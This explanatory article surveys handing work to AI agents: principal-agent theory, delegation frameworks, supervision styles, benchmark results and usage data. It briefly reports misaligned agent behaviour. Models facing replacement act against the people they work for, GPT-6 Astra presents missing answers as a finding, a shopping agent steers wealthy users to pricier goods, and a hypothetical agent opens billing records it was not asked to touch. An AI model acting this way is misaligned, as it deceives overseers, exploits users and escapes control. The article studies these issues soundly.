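# Handing economic and monitoring work from people to autonomous AI agents

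## What does it mean to delegate a job to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can run code, send messages, fill in web forms or make payments, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions. Companies use agents to do paid work, check the work of other agents, and bargain and pay on someone's behalf. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from economics and law.

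People use the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one. In an agent, the model chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, until the task is complete or the agent needs a person's input.

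Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives an example of the loop. Someone asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The plan didn't cover this, and the agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it may open the company's expense policy. With permission, it revises the plan and continues.

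Delegating a job to an AI agent means giving it a task and the authority to decide how to carry it out. Ordinary automation, such as a payroll program, repeats a procedure that somebody worked out beforehand, and it stops or makes a mistake when it meets a case outside that procedure. Delegation also changes what people have to check, because an agent may do the same task differently each time, whereas an engineer can inspect a fixed procedure once and then trust it.

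A principal can give an agent more or less freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, also distinguishes autonomy from authority. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them. An agent might have the authority to reorder stock but still need a manager's signature on every order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

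### Three roles in one small firm

Suppose a five-person firm sells appointment software to veterinary clinics. The clinics ask for a feature that texts pet owners reminders of their appointments.

With people in every role, one developer spends a few days writing the feature, settling dozens of small matters along the way, such as what should happen when a message fails to arrive. This is production, the making of the good or service itself. A colleague then reads the code, runs some tests, finds that clinics in another time zone would send their reminders in the middle of the night, and returns the code for correction. This is monitoring, which means checking someone's actions or output and stopping or correcting what is wrong. Meanwhile, the owner compares telecoms suppliers, negotiates the price per message, signs a contract and pays the first bill. Later she sells the finished feature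 to the clinics. Both buying and selling are exchange, which covers finding a trading partner, agreeing terms, and paying or delivering.

An agent could fill each of these roles. The owner describes the feature to a coding agent and gives it access to the firm's code. The agent picks a design, then writes, runs and revises the code. It also decides how to handle the failed messages, possibly without anyone at the firm learning that there was a choice to make. A second agent reviews the code, catches the time-zone error and blocks the release until the first has fixed it. Developers already build simple versions of this pair, in which one model call produces a draft and another evaluates it, in a loop. A third agent collects quotes from suppliers, agrees a price and pays from a budget. The supplier may well have its own agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises the case where the same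 company developed and operates the agents on both sides of a negotiation.

The firm does not have to hand over all of this at once. It could let an agent write the code while a person reviews it, or the reverse. It could also let an agent do all the preparation for a purchase but leave the final decision to the owner. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from agents, found that participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

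### The principal-agent problem

The owner had trouble delegating long before she considered using software. She cannot watch her developer all day, and she may not be able to judge the code even when she sees it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they do. Employers have it with employees, shareholders with managers, and citizens with elected politicians.

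Delegation can go wrong before any work begins, because a job applicant knows more about their own skill than the employer can find out and may exaggerate it. Economists call this hidden information problem adverse selection. Once the applicant has the job, the employer cannot see how hard they work. Economists call this hidden action problem moral hazard.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor one $500. A miner who works hard makes a good find two times in three, and a miner who shirks only one time in three. The employer can see the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from working hard and so shirks. In this deliberately crude model, the employer therefore sets the wage at zero and expects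 a profit of ⅓ × $2,000 + ⅔ × $500 = $1,000. If the employer instead pays a $100 bonus for a good find, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner, and expected profit rises to ⅔ × $1,900 + ⅓ × $500, or about $1,433. The bonus makes the miner want good finds, as the employer does, even though the employer still cannot see effort.

### When the delegate is software

An AI agent earns no wages, so a bonus doesn't motivate it. Most penalties don't work either, because fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom, and Kolt notes that AI agents value neither by default. Developers could perhaps build an agent that wants money for itself, but this would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was meant to resolve.

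The bonus may no longer be necessary. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent with no tendency to shirk. That would remove the gold-mine problem, but an agent could still work tirelessly at the wrong thing, because instructions, like contracts, never cover every case. Kolt borrows an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or what kind of marketing is acceptable, so the agent has to decide, and it may decide badly. Kolt sees competence as the usual weakness of AI agents, and motivation as that of human ones.

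Rauba and colleagues dispute that motivation is irrelevant when the delegate is an AI agent. They cite simulations in which models that faced replacement acted against the people they were working for, and they conclude that economists' tools for handling conflicting interests do apply to AI agents. Simulations under that kind of pressure are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding job would go wrong in this way. But the owner of the firm has a problem whichever side is right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Where information is poor, even a delegate with the same goals as its principal can do something the principal would have forbidden.

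A personal shopping agent is a good test of this because the user, who is the principal, gives the agent private information instead of lacking it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers an agent that, without being asked to, recommends more expensive products to users whose data suggest they are rich. The paper calls this adversarial delegation if the average price of the recommendations rises with the user's wealth, whether or not the agent intends it.

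Speed makes these problems harder to catch. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over. An agent that sends a hundred orders in a minute fits that description. Software can keep a complete log of its actions at almost no cost, which is an advantage over a human delegate. But somebody still has to read the log, and the verification cost (the cost of checking whether work is right) does not fall just because production has become cheap.

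If a firm employs ten bookkeepers, they make different mistakes and one will often notice another's, whereas ten copies of one AI agent may all misread the same invoice in the same way. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's, both within a firm and between firms that use the same agent, so they don't expect the mistakes to cancel out across the economy. Similarly, an agent that reviews code may miss the coding agent's errors if both use the same model. Copying also has an advantage, because once a developer corrects an error, every copy can have the correction.

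### What changes hands along with the task

When the owner gives her developer a job, she leaves much of the arrangement unstated. The developer knows roughly what they may spend, whom to ask, and who will be in trouble if the feature fails. A February 2026 framework called "intelligent delegation" is an attempt to spell out these terms for AI agents. It treats delegation as a series of decisions in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass along with the task. The delegator also has to make the purpose and limits clear, and the two sides need some grounds for trusting each other.

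For the text-message feature, authority might mean permission to change the messaging code and spend $200 on test messages. Responsibility is the duty to get the feature working, and accountability means having to answer for it if it doesn't work. The limits might bar access to the clinics' billing records. The purpose helps to settle cases that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent told that the clinics want fewer missed appointments has a better basis for deciding what to do when a message fails.

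Under the framework, the delegator splits the task into parts, and keeps splitting until each part has a precise test of success. It matches the parts to agents or people with the right skills and agrees in advance how it will monitor them. If a part fails and the damage is reversible, the delegator can reassign the work. If the damage is serious and permanent, the work stops or is escalated to a person. The delegator pays only after the work has been verified. Small, safe jobs can skip these steps because the overhead would outweigh the benefit.

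This is a design for how delegation should work, and existing systems fall well short of it. A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, accepts a task as complete when the agent marks it complete, with no further check. The design also relies heavily on work dividing into parts with clear tests, which is often possible for code but mostly not for a marketing plan. For such subjective work, the framework falls back on arbitration.

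Chains of delegation are harder still. Suppose the owner's assistant agent passes the feature to a coding agent, which passes the testing to a third agent. The owner has never dealt with the testing agent and may not know it exists. Under the framework, the coding agent checks the testing agent's work and sends a signed report up the chain, so the assistant relies on the coding agent's ability to check. Each agent should also pass on only the permissions the next one needs.

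Signed reports help, but a good deal of information is still lost along the chain of delegation. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and no one else sees what the testing agent has read there unless the agent passes it on. The model's internal calculations are very hard to interpret. Its explanation for a result may be reconstructed afterwards and differ from the reasoning that produced the result. Anthropic describes a related difficulty in its own products, where several subagents may work in parallel and the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow.

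With enough links in a delegation chain, it may become impossible to tell who is responsible for a failure. The framework's remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The first option looks weak for now because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, holding an agent liable would require it to own assets that a court could seize. A person or company therefore has to accept the liability for now, and the law has to determine which one.

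### Approving, watching and checking results

The owner also has to decide how closely to follow the work. The strictest option is to approve each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's products let users require approval for some actions and not others, so an agent can read a calendar freely but need permission to send an invitation. Approving every action becomes tedious when a task takes dozens of them, and users start to pay less attention to the requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open design question.

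A looser style is to let the agent proceed while a person watches and can interrupt. Anthropic's coding product adds a single approval at the start. The agent lays out its whole plan, the user edits and accepts it, and the user can still step in at any point afterwards. Reviewing the plan focuses the user on strategy, where Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgment. Interrupting works only if the person notices a problem in time, which depends on how fast the agent acts and how much of its work is visible. Both styles keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action or can step in before it takes effect.

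The loosest style of delegation is to review only results. The agent works alone and a person inspects the output, perhaps with a log to consult and an emergency off switch. This saves the most time and suits work with a clear test, but the reviewer can miss a bad method behind a good result. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business at a healthy profit by ethically dubious means, which are harder to measure than the profit.

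A principal can choose different styles for different tasks. The owner of the veterinary-software firm might leave the coding agent alone and check only the finished feature, since no clinic receives it until she releases it. But she might require her approval for every payment to a supplier, because she may not be able to get the money back.

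## How much paid work can agents do to a professional's standard?

If the owner of the veterinary-software firm checks only the finished feature, she saves a lot of time as long as the agent usually gets it right. Otherwise she spends that time rejecting work. She therefore needs to know how often an agent working alone delivers something a paying client would accept. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are a poor guide, because they favor short problems that a computer can mark. Two tests come closer to paid work, one using projects that freelancers had already completed and the other using the everyday tasks of a research group.

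### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis.

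Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. The professionals also reported how long each job took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large jobs, some above $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The full set represents more than 6,000 hours of work, worth $143,991.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The agent passes a project if a majority say yes, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they switched to an overall judgment with a written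 justification.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time and needed only 11.4 minutes on average to check work that takes a person days. However, they could compare the agent's work with a professional's version. A client who hires an agent has no such version, so checking may take longer.

At launch the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the full set's value. Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about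 99 projects.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. At launch, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it had to operate a graphical desktop. The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds in July than before, but a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is far too large for scaffolds alone to explain.

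Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the index as Opus 5.5, which came from the same company and was already one of the strongest models available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects most users to notice little difference between the two in everyday use, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. The index consists largely of such tasks, so it may show a larger gap between the strongest models than users notice in everyday use.

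The projects that agents passed in 2025 were mostly audio, image and text work. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports, and coded interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection across roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several faults. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the deliverables and missing parts 35.7%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Another 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. These agents passed only one project in forty, so the breakdown may not hold for an agent that passes two in five.

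The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief, which ensures that it contains everything the agent needs, including details that real clients often leave out.

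Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects, because the other 230 stay private to keep them out of the models' training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and reviews other groups' benchmarks, marks the index "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

Even if the 41.3% figure is accurate, a client who gave Fable 5.2 ten such projects could expect about four acceptable results, but would not know in advance which four. Someone would have to inspect all ten and have the unacceptable ones redone.

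### One research group's own tasks

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to get agents to do his job, and they failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). Epoch then expanded this into a larger test. The October round gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

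Epoch scored the work against a rubric of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), because Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece if an employee had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

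In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was easier to spot. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much into one chart that nothing in it was clear, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

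*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round of tests in November, again with six models and grading by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of many ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may not check their own work reliably.

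No model passed any task in the October results, partly because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before publishing them. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops the tasks agents have mastered, agents will keep failing it even as they master more tasks.

Epoch's standard is also higher than the Remote Labor Index's. A freelance client may accept a logo with small flaws, whereas Epoch requires an agent to meet every item in the rubric. Its tasks also call for more judgment about what is worth doing. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to infer a house style from examples or decide what an experiment should test. Eleven tasks from a single employer can't establish a percentage for the whole economy, but they show where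 agents must improve to get from a good draft to work that nobody needs to correct.

Agents did worse still when Epoch asked them for original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

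### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studies how an agent's success depends on task length. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and have agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to each agent's success rate to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may need only a few minutes.

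METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a horizon of more than ten hours. The margin of error was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Several stronger models have appeared since, but the choice of tasks affects the horizon even more than the choice of model. The essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% horizon between a month and several years for software tasks with easily checked results. That estimate is for March 2026, so it covers the same generation of models.

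One reason for such a long horizon, the essay suggests, is that a large team could finish many of these projects even if each person worked on only a small piece and knew little about the rest. So a job that would take one programmer a year may never require a person or agent to keep a year's worth of work in mind.

METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Most of METR's tasks come from software, so a long horizon is little evidence of how well agents draw floor plans or do marketing. The people in the comparison work without AI and the agents work without human help, according to a summary of a talk at the AI Engineer conference, so the time horizon doesn't measure how much faster a person works with an agent.

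### Why small error rates matter

Long tasks are harder partly because there are more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance that it finishes without an error is *p*¹⁰⁰. If the agent is right 99% of the time, this is about 37%. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%. An improvement that is hard to notice on a single step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails the whole task into one that usually completes it. This may partly explain why scores on long projects can rise so suddenly.

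The same arithmetic shows how much a 50% horizon can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, but it has a 99% chance of success only on a task with one step. If errors build up in this way, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less.

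The model underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If the first agent still errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of success then rises from 37% to 90%, the same as the more accurate agent's.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent misreads one brief in a hundred and gets every step of that job wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99 jobs. It gets 99% of steps right, like the first agent, but still completes 99% of its jobs.

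An agent's ability to repair its work depends on whether it gets a sign that something is wrong. A coding agent can run a test and see it fail, but a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch produces no error message. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures in 2025 to agents that could not verify and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the product or trying it out. GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment was a worse case because the missing answers were a clear warning, yet the model based its conclusion on them.

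### Physical work

Robots have begun to do some paid physical work, but the evidence covers a narrow range of tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a robot in a real factory, but about one attempt in 25 failed, and on a production line somebody has to deal with each failure.

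In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Mistakes matter less in a simulation than in a warehouse, where a dropped box may break.

### From separate tasks to a whole job

A high score on a set of tasks doesn't show that an agent can take over the job they come from, partly because the tests cover only a small part of most jobs. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI, compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89).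 These benchmarks don't show how well an agent would do the other 95% of tasks.

A job also includes work that belongs to no single task. The developer at the veterinary-software firm writes features, but also talks to the clinics, remembers why the firm rejected an idea last year, and notices when the owner has asked for the wrong thing. Someone also has to decide which task comes next and fit the results together. The Remote Labor Index leaves out most of this work by design, since every project comes with a complete brief and no client to talk to. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that computer use is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

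Mazeika and colleagues also distinguish between helping with a job and automating it. They cite a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, on which models performed nearly as well as people. They take this as evidence that AI could help people with their work, but they built their own index because such results don't show whether an agent can finish a project alone. An employer can gain a great deal from an agent that does half of a job well, but still has to employ someone for the other half. How much work people hand over in practice is therefore a separate question, and the experiments in which agents run whole shops test a complete job more directly.

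In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on professional tax work, an agent answered a client's question correctly but left out a deadline that a good accountant would have mentioned without being asked. The client, who had moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked whether selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for taxes. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the seller must have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and the next buyer took too long, she could lose the tax break.

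## How much work do people actually hand over?

An agent that omits a tax deadline may still be useful if an accountant reads its answer before the client does. Tests of agents working alone can't measure how long people let them run in practice, how often people step in, or which decisions people keep for themselves. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which has records of how customers use its models.

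Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of data. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't tell which requests belong together, so it examines each tool call (a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message) separately. Claude labels the records because privacy rules keep Anthropic's researchers from reading them.

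### How long an agent works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work on a user's message. It ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months.

The longest turns did get longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this is because newcomers changed the mix of users, whose number doubled by mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

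Turn length is a rough guide to how much work people hand over, because it depends on the model's speed as well as how ambitious the job is. A 45-second turn might also completely fix a small bug or be the first of a dozen attempts at a large one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

During the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, though Anthropic has since made automated approval the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

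Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise, though a person who trusts the agent enough to stop approving its actions would seem to have less reason to interrupt it. In the first week, for example, the developer at the veterinary-software firm reads every proposed edit before it happens, and so seldom needs to stop the agent halfway through. Some months later, the developer lets the agent run and stops it after noticing that it has opened the clinics' billing records.

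That explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five or more a day. These unusually keen users may have trusted the agent from the start, while people who distrusted it may have given up. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes experienced users missed in the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

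Claude Code sometimes hands decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). An agent's questions are a useful safeguard, but only for choices the agent recognizes as important.

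### Nearly a million actions

To look beyond its own coding product, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

People were less involved in complex work. According to Claude's assessment, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users.

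The 73% figure is an upper bound on the human involvement Anthropic can see, so at least 27% of the actions had none that was visible. Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels against data they could inspect. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent might be screening a message written by someone who wasn't directing the agent. However, a customer's employees may review the finished work in their own systems, where Anthropic can't observe them.

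The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of actions, not jobs. Suppose an agent takes 125 actions to handle each complaint, and only the last, emailing the customer, is irreversible. Then only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. Counting actions also gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, such as coding, so software's share of jobs may be well below half.

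All these figures come from one provider, and customers of other companies may behave differently. Some of the activity may not be real work. For example, Claude ordered cryptocurrency trades with little human direction, but Anthropic cannot tell whether real money moved. Anthropic also believes that many of the riskiest actions in the sample were security tests.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

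Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. If the gap is large, people could hand over much more work to current models just by loosening their supervision.

Anthropic argues that users were probably learning to rely on abilities the models already had, partly because the longest turns lengthened steadily. If capability alone determined autonomy, their length should have jumped with each new model. However, the published trend is a seven-day average, and people don't all switch to a new model on the same day, both of which would smooth out a jump. Anthropic was also improving the product daily, so users may have been responding to better software around the model.

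Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models improved over those months, and a better model needs less help, so the same figures could appear even if staff had always given the agent as much freedom as it could handle.

The third argument compares the length of turns with METR's time horizons. METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because the horizon is measured in human working time and the turn in the agent's. If an agent did five hours of human work in a half-hour turn, there would be no gap between what it can do and what it was given. People who need dependable results also have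 good reason to assign much smaller pieces of work than a 50% horizon suggests, and to check each one.

A direct test would randomly assign similar tasks to closely and loosely supervised agents, then compare the quality of the results and the time people spent fixing them. Usage records can't replace this test, because people give an agent more freedom on tasks where they expect it to do well. There is probably some overhang in software, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works. But Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take significant effort. People in those fields may be withholding autonomy for that reason, even if the agent is usually right.

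### Who decides what, and who decides how

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined the decisions made within about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

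On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and left the rest to Claude. A typical session had about four turns. Each user message led to around ten actions by Claude, rising to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The work also changed over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing documents rose from about 10% to 20%. The researchers compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27%, though they consider these prices too coarse to read as dollar amounts.

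Users who knew more about the task got more from each instruction. The classifier rated expertise from how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The rating concerns the task rather than the person's job title, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

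A novice's message typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of this gap exists because experts bring different work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

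Success also rose with expertise, mostly at the lower end of the scale. The strictest measure required hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had achieved their goal. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the rest.

A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations met the strict measure 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. So a manager at one of the veterinary clinics, who knows exactly when pet owners need a reminder, might direct a coding agent almost as well as a programmer.

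The link between expertise and success partly reflects how they were measured. The classifier rates both from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. More importantly for delegation, the study covers only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It leaves out agents that run without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore excludes the work that people have handed over most completely.

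### From doing to supervising in established companies

Claude Code users have chosen to work with an agent, and most of their work is software. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study for MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future, covers more typical workplaces. The researchers followed more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and real estate, and manufacturing, and interviewed managers, workers and the technical staff building AI applications.

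In these companies, people increasingly supervised work they used to do by hand. Doctors reviewed notes that software had drafted from recordings of their appointments. The drug company BMS aimed to prepare an application for drug approval in three or four months instead of about six by having AI draft sections from its internal documents. The first attempts failed, and the company kept going only after it set up a program to improve such projects in two-week rounds. Even then, a person who knew what a good application looks like had to check the drafts.

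Another company let AI read its customers' questions but not answer them. A language model summarized and sorted each inquiry, then an older kind of software robot sent a fixed reply for that category. The company didn't want the model to write to customers because it couldn't predict exactly what the model would say.

AI agents came up only near the end of the research, mostly in areas where companies already used a lot of AI, such as software development and customer service. Armstrong and Shah see them as an incremental step beyond robotic process automation, in which a program repeats a fixed series of clicks and a person handles the exceptions. An agent can handle more of the exceptions itself, but the supervisor has more to judge when there are several ways to reach a goal and quality matters.

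People may supervise AI poorly. Armstrong and Shah describe a moral hazard in which a worker passes on impressive-looking AI output without checking it, knowing that nobody is likely to trace an error back to them. The company then has much less supervision than its nominal human in the loop suggests. Armstrong and Shah suggest random checks, like those in airport security.

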